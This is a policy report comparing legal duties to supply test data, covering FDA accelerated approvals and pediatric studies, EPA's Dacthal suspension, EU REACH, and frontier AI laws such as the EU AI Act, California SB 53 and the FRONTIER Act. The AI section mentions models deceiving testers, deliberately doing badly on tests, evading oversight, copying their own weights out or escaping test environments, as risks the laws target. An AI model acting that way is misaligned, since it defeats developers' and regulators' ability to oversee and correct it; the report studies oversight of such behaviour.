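Starting the confirmatory trial earlier seems to help. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports FDA data showing that cancer drugs took an average of three years to move from accelerated to full approval if the trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 4.9 years if it began later. Part of the difference arises because a trial that starts earlier has less left to do at that point. Patients still benefit, because they spend less time taking an unproven drug. The drugs themselves may also explain some of the difference. *Factors in Time to Full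 Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, which followed 102 cancer approvals, found that the most beneficial drugs tended to complete their trials soonest.

### What Congress changed in 2022

In June 2021 FDA gave accelerated approval to Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after its advisers had voted against ordinary approval. Three of the advisers resigned. The next year, a federal inspector general found that 104 drugs with accelerated approval had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of these had passed their original completion dates. Congress amended the law in December 2022, in four main ways:

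1. FDA may require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, or within a set time afterwards.
2. FDA sets conditions for the trial by the date of approval. According to RAPS, these may include enrolment targets and a deadline for the final study plan.
3. The company must report on its progress about every 180 days, instead of once a year.
4. FDA can withdraw an approval by a shorter procedure. Under the old rules, a company could demand a public hearing like the one on Makena. FDA must now give notice and reasons, offer a meeting with its commissioner or a deputy, and consider a written appeal, as PolicyRisk, a regulatory news site, summarises the steps. A company's failure to pursue the trial diligently is enough to start the process.

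The first change is probably the most important because it moves part of the duty to the period before sale, when delay costs the company money. The other three still depend on FDA acting against a drug that patients are already taking.

In the draft guidance, FDA says it generally intends to use the new power. It will normally consider a trial to be under way if the company has begun to enrol patients, set a completion date consistent with diligent work, and made enough progress to suggest the trial will finish on time. If FDA expects recruitment to be especially hard after approval, it may require the company to finish enrolling patients first. It may make exceptions for some rare diseases, and for trials that have to wait for an event such as an outbreak.

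### How FDA has used the new powers

Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reports that Richard Pazdur, then FDA's head of cancer medicine, told a conference he would refuse accelerated approval if a drug's confirmatory trial was not under way, even if the drug seemed safe and effective. Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit* notes that this requirement affected two applications from Regeneron in March 2024.

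Citeline's *FDORA Effect?* reports that ten of the 11 new drugs that received accelerated approval in 2023 had confirmatory trials under way or complete. The exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease. For comparison, *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* found that for 100 of 133 cancer approvals (75%) between 1992 and 2022, the confirmatory trial had begun by the time of approval.

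Eleven drugs are too few to be sure that the increase from 75% to 91% reflects progress. Even if the true rate had stayed at 75%, a result of ten or more out of 11 would occur about one time in five. The older figure also covers only cancer drugs, and only those whose approvals FDA had since converted or withdrawn.

FDA makes exceptions. In September 2025 it approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder with fewer than 150 known patients in the United States, before the confirmatory trial had enrolled anyone. The company had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher for faster FDA review, which it would receive only if the drug was approved. If FDA had insisted on the trial first, there might have been no trial and no drug. But the exception applies in cases where recruiting patients after approval is likely to be hardest. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the company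 had to begin enrolment in early 2026.

#### Withdrawals

FDA used the shorter procedure in February 2024 to withdraw approval of Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The case took seven months from proposal to withdrawal, compared with 30 for Makena and 11 for Avastin. At the hypothetical sales of $100 million a year, the value of contesting a withdrawal would fall from $250 million over 30 months to about $58 million over seven. Companies have contested only these three withdrawals, so Pepaxto is the only test of the new procedure.

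Most companies withdraw a drug when FDA asks them to, and FDA has been asking more often. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawn cancer approvals from 1999 to 2021 and 25 since. They also cite an analysis that found the average time to withdrawal for cancer drugs fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. Most of the second period came before the new law, so the law cannot be the main cause. If the analysis grouped drugs by their date of approval, it also overstates the fall, because any drug approved in 2020 and withdrawn by 2024 was withdrawn in less than five years.

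FDA has been more patient with some drugs. In 2016 it approved Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The drug is meant to make patients' bodies produce a missing protein. Key FDA staff thought a level of at least 10% of normal was needed to predict a benefit, but patients in the trials had reached less than 1%. The maker, Sarepta, missed its deadline for confirmatory data and was still selling the drug in April 2026. In November 2025 it published trials of two similar drugs, which did not significantly improve patients' ability to climb stairs, but it plans to ask for full approval anyway.

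FDA could treat a late trial like the one for Exondys 51 as grounds for withdrawing the drug if it found that the company had not been diligent. But families of children with a fatal disease often want to keep the drug. Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe how FDA tried to halt shipments of another Sarepta product, then partly reversed itself after parents protested. So a threat to withdraw a drug can be as hard to carry out as the ban on shipping.

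### Studies in children

The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 requires companies to study many new medicines in children. The duty applies to a new active ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing schedule or route of administration. Drugs for rare diseases are mostly exempt. FDA had tried to impose the duty by regulation in 1998, but a court ruled in 2002 that the agency lacked the authority.

FDA usually lets a company postpone these studies, often until it has safety data from adults. Waiting for the children's studies before approving the drug would keep a proven treatment from adults who need it. But postponement means the company still owes the studies after it starts selling the drug, as with accelerated approval.

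The duty to study medicines in children is weaker than the duty to complete trials after accelerated approval, partly because FDA can extend the deadline for a postponed study, and the new date then replaces the original in FDA's statistics. A company has to request the extension at least 90 days before the deadline and show that it still meets the conditions for postponement.

Second, the sanctions are milder. When a company misses a deadline, FDA sends it a letter, gives it 45 days to reply, and publishes both the letter and the reply. FDA can also treat the drug as misbranded and then ask a court to stop sales or seize the product. But the act forbids FDA to withdraw the drug's approval over a missing study, and until 2026 it also ruled out fines and criminal penalties.

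On February 3, 2026, Congress removed the second restriction in a law that *President Trump Signs McCaul's Give Kids A Chance Act Into Law* (Office of Rep. Michael McCaul, 2026) presents mainly as a childhood cancer measure. According to *The Dark Side of PREA* (Karst, 2026), FDA can now seek penalties, but only after sending the company a letter, considering its reply and finding that it lacked "due diligence". FDA cannot penalise a company that has stopped selling the drug, and it still cannot withdraw the approval.

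Karst, a lawyer who has written about these rules since 2000, thinks the duty can be too harsh, because the studies are expensive and a company must do them even if they would wipe out the drug's profits. He also points out that generic drugs are exempt, so a company might escape the duty by winning approval for a generic copy of its own product and giving up the original approval. He knows of no company that has done this, and FDA told him that it would have to decide the question as a matter of policy.

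### Which studies run late

The table compares the three duties using FDA's figures for September 30, 2024. It shows the share of open requirements that were off schedule, first for all of them and then excluding pending studies, which were not yet due to start.

| Legal power | Main sanctions in 2024 | Off schedule | Share | Share without pending studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | Withdrawal of approval | 19 of 113 | 17% | 23% |
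| Section 505(o)(3) safety studies | Fines, ban on shipping | 218 of 885 | 25% | 40% |
| Studies in children | Public letter, seizure or court order, no fines | 252 of 620 | 41% | 66% |

The order is what one would expect if stronger sanctions made companies work faster. But the same tables from FDA also separate conventional drugs from biological products, such as vaccines and antibodies, and there the pattern breaks down:

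| Legal power | Conventional drugs off schedule | Biological products off schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | 10 of 65 (15%) | 9 of 48 (19%) |
| Section 505(o)(3) safety studies | 170 of 648 (26%) | 48 of 237 (20%) |
| Studies in children | 235 of 476 (49%) | 17 of 144 (12%) |

For biological products, the duty to study medicines in children has the weakest sanctions but the lowest share of late studies. Its share is still the lowest when pending studies are excluded, at 22%, compared with 26% for accelerated approval and 32% for safety studies. Studies in children are four times as likely to be off schedule for conventional drugs as for biological products. Sanctions cannot explain this difference, because they are essentially the same for both types of product. FDA gives no reason for it. One possible reason is that vaccine makers want the results anyway, since children are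 the main market for many vaccines.

#### Recruitment

Difficulty in finding patients does not explain the overall ranking either. Confirmatory trials have the lowest share off schedule, even though they should have the most trouble recruiting, since their patients can already get the drug. Many safety studies use animals or existing health records and recruit nobody. Early enrolment may partly explain why fewer confirmatory trials are off schedule. In 2022 the inspector general found that, among drugs with unfinished trials, 34% had trials past their completion dates. In FDA's 2024 figures, 19% of the confirmatory trials still awaiting a final report were off schedule. The two counts use different definitions, but the fall is large.

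Difficulty recruiting participants is a better explanation for delays in children's studies, because fewer children than adults have most diseases and parents may hesitate to enrol them. But it does not explain the low figure for biological products.

#### Selection of drugs

Drugs that receive accelerated approval are unusual. More than 80% of these approvals are now for cancer, according to Fierce Pharma, and cancer specialists have long experience of running the trials that these approvals require. FDA also says it will not grant accelerated approval if an adequate trial is infeasible, which excludes some of the studies most likely to run late. Studies in children are not screened in this way, and a company can owe them on almost any new drug.

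*Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* covers 52 accelerated approvals of drugs that FDA had singled out as potential major advances. In January 2024, 20 of the required trials were still open, and five of those (25%) were delayed. That rate is no better than for accelerated approvals in general. If selection alone explained the delays, the most promising drugs should have very few late trials, but 20 trials are too few to settle the matter.

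Stricter rules may also change which drugs go through accelerated approval, since a company that can obtain ordinary approval owes no confirmatory trial. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that researchers who studied 385 cancer approvals worry that FDA now uses the accelerated route too little. If more drugs avoid that route, whether the remaining trials finish on time will be a weaker measure of how well the duty works.

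#### Deadlines that FDA resets

FDA counts a study in children as late only if it misses its latest extended deadline, but measures the other two kinds of study against their original timetables. This makes studies in children look more punctual than they are. If FDA used their original deadlines too, the 41% would be higher and the gap wider. However, extensions could explain some of the low figure for biological products if FDA grants them more often for those products. Its tables do not show how many extensions it has granted.

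#### What withdrawal does to the count

Withdrawal also lowers the share of late trials without making any company work faster. When FDA withdraws an approval, it normally releases the company from the trial, which removes it from the list of open requirements. A late study in children stays on the list, because FDA cannot withdraw the drug over it. Only 113 requirements for accelerated approval were open, so a few withdrawals can noticeably change the share. If ten more late trials had remained on the list, the share off schedule would have been 24% (29 of 123), almost the same as for safety studies.

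The figures are therefore only weak evidence that tougher sanctions get studies finished on time. The case is stronger for withdrawal, which FDA has used dozens of times, than for fines, which it does not seem to have used for late safety studies. Starting the trial before approval has the most direct evidence, although that evidence also comes from comparing drugs that differ in other ways.

The February 2026 law offers a cleaner test of whether fines matter, because it added fines for late studies in children and left the duty to do them largely unchanged. If fines matter, the share of these studies that are off schedule should fall relative to the share for safety studies. In its regular reports to Congress on studies in children, FDA must now also list any penalties it imposes. FDA announced its figures for September 2024 only in April 2026, in its *Report on the Performance of Drug and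 Biologics Firms* (2026). With the same delay, the first figures from after the change, for September 2026, will appear in about April 2028.

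## Rules that stop sales when data are missing

Two other regimes tie the right to sell a product to test data much more closely than the US rules on studies in children do. Under US pesticide law, EPA can suspend a product if its maker has not supplied test results the agency asked for. Under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals regulation, a company may not sell a chemical in quantity until it has filed a set of safety data.

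### How EPA calls in data on pesticides

Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), registration is a licence to sell a pesticide for stated uses. A company must show that the product will not cause "unreasonable adverse effects", a test that weighs risks against economic and social benefits. The company bears that burden for as long as the product stays registered, and EPA must re-evaluate each registered pesticide every 15 years.

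When EPA decides that it needs more data to support an existing registration, it sends the makers a data call-in, a notice that lists the studies they owe. It does not have to find first that the pesticide may be dangerous, as it did for industrial chemicals under TSCA's risk trigger. EPA's *Suspension of Registrations under FIFRA* sets out the steps:

1. Each company has 90 days to show that it is taking appropriate steps to respond.
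2. It must then submit the studies by the deadlines in the notice.
3. If it fails to do so, EPA may issue a notice of intent to suspend the product.
4. The suspension takes effect 30 days later, unless the company complies in full or someone whom the notice adversely affects asks for a hearing.

A suspension generally stops the company and its distributors from selling the product until EPA lifts it. Customers who have already bought the product can keep using it.

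On paper this is a stronger sanction than FDA's fines, because a suspended product brings in no new sales. EPA's list of current suspensions, last updated in June 2025, has 46 products, many of them minor, such as pool algaecides and flea shampoos. The most recent suspensions date from October 2020 and the oldest, of two weedkillers, from December 1984. A company that leaves a product suspended for 40 years has presumably decided that it isn't worth the cost of the tests. In such cases the rule takes an untested product off the market without EPA having to prove any danger. The list is less informative about products that companies want to keep, because those suspensions end when the data arrive.

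### Dacthal

Dacthal, or DCPA, is a weedkiller that farmers used mainly on crops such as broccoli, cabbage and onions. AMVAC Chemical Corporation was the only manufacturer. By 1999 EPA had indications that DCPA affected the thyroid in rats. In January 2013 EPA sent AMVAC a call-in for more than 20 studies, all due within three years. One was a comparative thyroid assay, which tests for thyroid effects in adult animals and in their young before and after birth.

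According to EPA (2024), several of the studies that AMVAC submitted between 2013 and 2021 were inadequate, and the company did not submit others, including the thyroid assay. In May 2021 it sent a preliminary report meant to find suitable doses for the assay. On April 28, 2022, when the missing data were six years overdue, EPA issued a notice of intent to suspend. AMVAC asked for a hearing, and in August 2022 it submitted the full thyroid study.

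#### What the study found

EPA published the results in its later emergency order (Federal Register, 2024). Fetal rats had lower levels of two thyroid hormones at a dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day, while their mothers showed no adverse thyroid effects at 10 milligrams. EPA estimated that workers who handled DCPA were exposed to as much as 2.42 milligrams, so a pregnant worker could receive more than twice the dose that affected fetal rats without noticing any effect on herself.

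EPA also estimated that some pregnant workers' exposure could be 4 to 20 times the level it considered safe for a fetus. That ratio is larger because regulators set safe levels below the doses that cause effects in animals.

Protective equipment did not solve the problem. Product labels allowed workers back into a treated field after 12 hours, but for many crops and tasks residues stayed at unsafe levels for 25 days or more. Spray drift was a concern more than 300 feet from the edge of a field.

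EPA relied on medical research that links similar hormone changes during pregnancy to low birth weight, impaired brain development and lower IQ. It added that when such problems appeared later, people would be unlikely to recognise them as the result of a pesticide. The evidence does not prove that DCPA harmed any particular child.

#### The suspension for missing data

An administrative law judge ruled for EPA on May 16, 2023, and two days later the agency completed its assessment of people's exposure to DCPA. The suspension did not take effect until August 22. The list of filings in EPA's *AMVAC Chemical Corporation* (2023) shows that the company and the agency twice jointly asked the Environmental Appeals Board to enter a final decision, and the Board refused both times. On August 16, the company and the agency signed a settlement to speed up delivery of the remaining data.

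By then AMVAC had delivered the thyroid study, so EPA based the suspension on other studies that were still missing. The suspension covered only the technical-grade product, the concentrate used to make the weedkillers farmers buy (EPA, 2023). Shops and distributors could keep selling finished products made before the suspension.

In November 2023 AMVAC submitted enough data and EPA lifted the suspension, even though the agency had concluded six months earlier that DCPA posed serious risks to fetuses. The rule was working as Congress wrote it. A suspension for missing data is meant to obtain the data, so a company that supplies them can resume sales regardless of what they show. To stop sales because of the danger, EPA had to use a different power with a legal test that is much harder to meet.

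#### The emergency suspension

EPA can cancel a pesticide's registration if the risks outweigh the benefits, but the company can demand a hearing, which EPA expected to take at least 18 months for DCPA. To suspend sales in the meantime, EPA must find an "imminent hazard", which courts have read as a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the year or two that cancellation takes. Even then, the company can normally have a hearing before the suspension begins. EPA can skip that hearing only in an emergency, which one court took to mean that serious harm is likely within the three or four months the hearing would last.

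AMVAC tried to keep the weedkiller DCPA on the market by reducing exposure. In July 2023 it asked to give up uses on turf, and by December it had cancelled several products. In April and May 2024 it offered to limit how much each worker handled, restrict how farmers sprayed, and leave buffer zones around fields. It also told EPA in April that it had paused sales of its remaining DCPA until the agency approved new labels.

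EPA concluded that these measures did not remove all the risks. It could not enforce a voluntary halt, and growers still held stocks of DCPA, which they used year-round on certain crops. The agency also weighed the effect on farmers. Growers of bok choy, collards and kale had few other weedkillers to apply before their crops emerged, and growers of green onions and leeks in California had no good substitute. For most other crops, DCPA's benefits were medium or low, and EPA expected little effect on consumers.

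On August 6, 2024, EPA suspended all DCPA products and banned their use, the first such emergency order in almost 40 years. The order would have stayed in force during any hearing, so AMVAC, unlike the maker of Makena, could not earn money by prolonging the dispute. Within about three weeks, AMVAC agreed to cancel its remaining US DCPA products, and it later announced that it would also cancel its registrations abroad. EPA announced the final cancellation on October 22, 2024, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Current Status of Dimethyl Tetrachloroterephthalate*. Nobody may use remaining stocks, and EPA notes that AMVAC set up a voluntary programme for customers to return them.

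### Why a strong sanction took nine years to use

The case lasted 11 years and seven months from the call-in to the emergency order. More than half of that time passed between the deadline for the thyroid study and EPA's first formal threat.

| Period | What was happening | Length |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to January 2016 | AMVAC had time to do the studies | 3 years |
| January 2016 to April 2022 | The thyroid study was overdue, but EPA had not moved to suspend | 6 years 3 months |
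| April to August 2022 | EPA had issued its notice and was waiting for the study | 4 months |
| August 2022 to May 2023 | EPA analysed the study and estimated exposure | 9 months |
| May 2023 to August 2024 | EPA negotiated with AMVAC and prepared the order | 1 year 3 months |

EPA has not fully explained the six years. Part of the reason may be that AMVAC kept sending studies in response to the call-in, and EPA had to decide whether each one was good enough. A company that has partly complied is harder to act against than one that has sent nothing. Suspension is also slow and expensive once a company contests it. EPA won its case, but almost 16 months passed between the notice and the suspension.

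The most important reason is probably that a registration continues until EPA acts. FIFRA makes the company responsible for showing that its product meets the legal standard, but AMVAC could keep selling DCPA while the evidence was missing. The penalty for delay was large but unlikely to come soon, and in the meantime AMVAC lost no sales and postponed both the expense of the study and the consequences of its result.

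In announcing the emergency order, EPA credited the Biden administration's "unprecedented efforts" to obtain the overdue data. This is weak evidence because the government was praising itself. But EPA already had the power to suspend the product in 2016, so much of the difference must come from how willing its managers were to use that power.

AMVAC had probably started work on the full study before EPA threatened it with the 2022 notice, since there was already a preliminary report in May 2021. The notice may therefore not be why the study arrived four months later, after the call-in had failed to produce it in nine years. The months after August 2023 are better evidence that stopping sales matters. AMVAC supplied the rest of the data within about three months of losing the right to sell its concentrate, although it had also just signed a settlement that committed it to do so.

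Legislators could remove the advantage of delay by making a registration lapse if a study is not filed by its due date, unless the agency grants more time. The company, rather than the agency, would then have to act first, but it would also have a strong reason to file even a poor study by the deadline, which is the main difficulty with REACH.

### "No data, no market"

REACH stands for Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals, and has been in force since June 2007. Its article on registration has the title "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), and the registration must contain the data that the regulation lists. The list grows with the company's annual tonnage:

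| Tonnes a year | Main safety data added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties, skin irritation and allergy, gene mutations in bacteria, short-term harm to water fleas and algae |
| 10 to 100 | Repeated doses over 28 days, a first screen for effects on reproduction, short-term harm to fish |
| 100 to 1,000 | Repeated doses over 90 days, harm to the developing fetus, long-term harm to aquatic life |
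| 1,000 or more | Further studies of reproduction and development, long-term harm to sediment organisms and birds |

Tonnage is only a rough measure of exposure. A highly toxic chemical made in small amounts may need few tests, and some older substances in the lowest band need only physical data. But tonnage is easy to measure, and the duty applies without anyone having to show that a chemical may be dangerous. The 1,000-tonne list even includes long-term effects on birds, which the quail test that EPA failed to defend in *Vinyl Institute* was meant to measure. Under REACH, though, companies should consider the data on mammals before they run such a test.

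Companies that make the same substance must normally register it together and share the cost of the data, so a rival cannot use the results for free. For chemicals already on the market, REACH set registration deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018, with the highest-volume chemicals due first. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances, whereas EPA has issued test orders for 14 chemicals since 2016. These figures are not equivalent, because a registration can rely on old studies instead of new tests.

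REACH also lets a company give reasons for not running a test. It treats tests on vertebrate animals as a last resort. A company may instead use results for a similar chemical, a computer model, or a combination of weaker evidence, if it justifies the choice. For most of the tests in the two highest tonnage bands, it must submit a proposal to ECHA before it begins. The regulator therefore doesn't have to justify a test for each chemical, but ECHA still has to judge thousands of companies' reasons for leaving tests out.

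### Who checks the files

When a registration arrives, ECHA checks that it contains all the required items, but this check does not establish that the science is sound. The company then receives a registration number and can sell the chemical.

ECHA examines the quality of the data later, in compliance checks on a selection of registrations, and the law originally required it to check at least 5% in each tonnage band. In 2020 the European Commission raised the minimum to 20%, with a deadline at the end of 2023 for substances registered at 100 tonnes or more and at the end of 2027 for the rest. ECHA reported that by the end of 2023 it had checked more than 15,000 registrations, about 21% of those subject to the full requirements. It carried out around 300 checks in 2023. At that pace, one check for each of 20,000 substances would take more than 65 years.

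In studies published from 2015 onwards, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and its Environment Agency assessed the overall quality of the files by screening registrations for the highest-volume chemicals against the main data requirements. They later extended the work to the 100-to-1,000-tonne band. In 2018 they concluded that about a third of the registrations for the highest-volume chemicals did not comply, and that many others were too complex to classify without closer examination.

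The European chemical industry's trade association, Cefic, replied that a registration can lack a test and still contain the information needed. Companies and regulators often disagreed about whether data on a similar chemical were good enough, and REACH tells companies to avoid animal tests where they can. This is a fair reason not to treat every disputed file as concealment, but it does not excuse weak justifications. In 2019 Cefic launched a programme for its members to review and improve their registrations. The German studies are still a better guide to the overall quality of the files than ECHA's own results, because ECHA concentrates on registrations it suspects have gaps.

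If a compliance check finds such a gap, ECHA orders the company to supply the information by a deadline, and the company can generally keep selling in the meantime. If it misses the deadline, ECHA refers the case to national authorities, who decide on penalties. So "no data, no market" keeps a chemical off the market if its maker files no data, but is much more lenient if the data are poor. Once a chemical is registered, its maker can generally keep selling it while still owing data, much as AMVAC did between 2016 and 2022.

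The European Commission promised in 2020 to revise REACH and first planned to publish a proposal in 2022, but it had not published one by the end of 2025. The ideas under discussion included a power to revoke the registration numbers of companies that do not correct their files, and a ten-year limit on registrations. With that limit, a company would have to renew its file to stay on the market, even if ECHA had never checked the file. ECHA would also have to judge the renewals while many registrations from the first rounds were still unexamined.

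## Laws and bills on testing and reporting by AI developers

As of December 2026, the main laws on frontier AI in Europe and the United States are the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. They apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Only the AI Act clearly requires them to test their models. SB 53 mainly requires them to publish their own safety plans and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027, and two bills in Congress would create federal duties.

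The answers in this table are readings of the texts, not court rulings.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Is a developer that never looked for misalignment in breach? | Must a worrying internal test result reach an authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 55, with its code of practice | In force | Yes, in practice | Yes, in a report due by the model's release |
| California SB 53 | In force | Only if it broke its own published plan | Only in summary, as part of a risk assessment |
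| New York RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Applies from January 2027, audits from 2028 | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Depends on future regulations | In summary, and through outside assessors at the largest companies |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill in the House | No | Possibly, if the model tried to evade oversight |

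### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act (2024) covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model carries such risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Like the tonnage thresholds under REACH, this threshold is based on scale, so nobody has to show first that the model may be dangerous.

Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. For models already on the market in August 2025, they have until August 2027 to comply.

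The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) covers misalignment, which Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not mention. Companies can sign the code as a way to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance by other means.

The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the chapter lists misalignment and deception among the possible sources of this risk. Signatories must also guard against models that deceive their testers, for example by deliberately doing badly on tests, and must normally bring in outside evaluators. A signatory that never looked for misalignment would break these commitments and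 struggle to argue that it had met article 55.

Signatories must report worrying test results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must give the office a report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, so the developer is still the first to interpret its own results. It must update the report if later evidence seriously undermines those reasons.

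Serious incidents have a separate and faster procedure. The act requires a report "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines that run from when the developer learns its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company
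- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

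On paper, the EU AI Act is the closest AI equivalent to the laws that require companies to supply data if they want to sell a product. It shares REACH's main weakness, because the AI Office has to tell a serious investigation from a superficial one. The act's duties apply to models on the EU market, so it is less certain that they cover a model that a developer keeps for its own use.

### California's SB 53

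Before California passed SB 53, its governor asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach that included incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation. The law has substantial provisions on incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but little on third-party evaluation.

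*California SB 53* (2025), available in full from AGORA, places its heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

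#### A duty to test that the company writes itself

The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. These include the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. But no state agency approves the framework, and the law does not specify which tests a company must run.

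A company that promised only a few superficial tests for misalignment would therefore probably comply by running them. The law also calls for thresholds based on a model's "capabilities", so a developer could test whether a model is able to evade control without testing whether it is inclined to try. Failing to look for misalignment breaches the law mainly when the company has publicly said it would look, so a vague framework is safer for the company than a precise one.

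#### What has to be reported

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
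2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer does not have to file an incident report for deception that occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", whereas section 8(e) covers test results as well as accidents. There is a good argument for this exemption, since without it the companies that tested most thoroughly would file the most reports, another version of Wagner's penalty for knowledge. But it also exempts the evidence that a misalignment investigation is most likely to produce.

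Some of that evidence should also reach the state through summaries that large developers must send to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). These summaries cover any assessment the developers have made of catastrophic risk from internal use, and are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Before they release a model, large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for the confidential summaries and for incident reports, which members of the public can also file.

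A summary can leave out a lot, but a company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who assesses such risks can report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, and the law forbids the company to retaliate. This may be the law's most useful provision when a company has played down a worrying test result.

#### Enforcement

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. It applies only to large developers, for whom $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine if they don't. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is an advocacy group's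 view, but it fits the text of the law, which requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports and gives it no power to inspect developers.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same four kinds of incident and the same exemption for tests. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

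New York is stricter in some respects. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, so it cannot extend the deadline by delaying a formal conclusion. It needs the state's agreement to send its summaries of internal risk less often than every three months. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can consider further reporting requirements. New York could therefore ask for more detail about internal tests without passing another statute, but the office has no similar power to order a test.

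Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Its law also has a 72-hour deadline and a "reasonable belief" standard. Developers must publish a redacted copy of each audit report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit and framework duties begin only in January 2028.

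The Illinois Senate Democrats describe the audits as annual checks on compliance with the law. Such an auditor can find out whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but a developer that promised very little may still pass.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before a House committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that month that House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor.

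#### Reports within 72 hours

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps California's four kinds of incident but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, and any unauthorised access to its weights, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They would have 72 hours from when they had grounds for a reasonable belief that the incident had occurred.

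The exemption for tests designed to elicit deception remains, but it applies only to deception. If a model escaped from a test environment, the developer would probably have to report a loss of control even if the test was about escaping. This is uncertain because the bill does not define loss of control. A narrow definition could exempt most escapes from reporting, while a very broad one could give the Under Secretary too many minor reports. The bill requires the Under Secretary to review every developer's report but sets no deadline, which is risky given what happened to EPA's substantial-risk notices.

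#### Who would have to look

Like SB 53, the bill would require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation. These could include tests for misalignment, which the bill itself does not require. Its list of required contents also omits SB 53's reference to models that get around oversight. Whether a developer that never looked for misalignment would be in breach therefore depends on regulations that have not been written.

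Developers above two size thresholds would also have outsiders checking their work:

| Developer | Size, over the previous three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Yearly audit of whether it follows its framework |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Ongoing assessment of whether its framework and safeguards are adequate |

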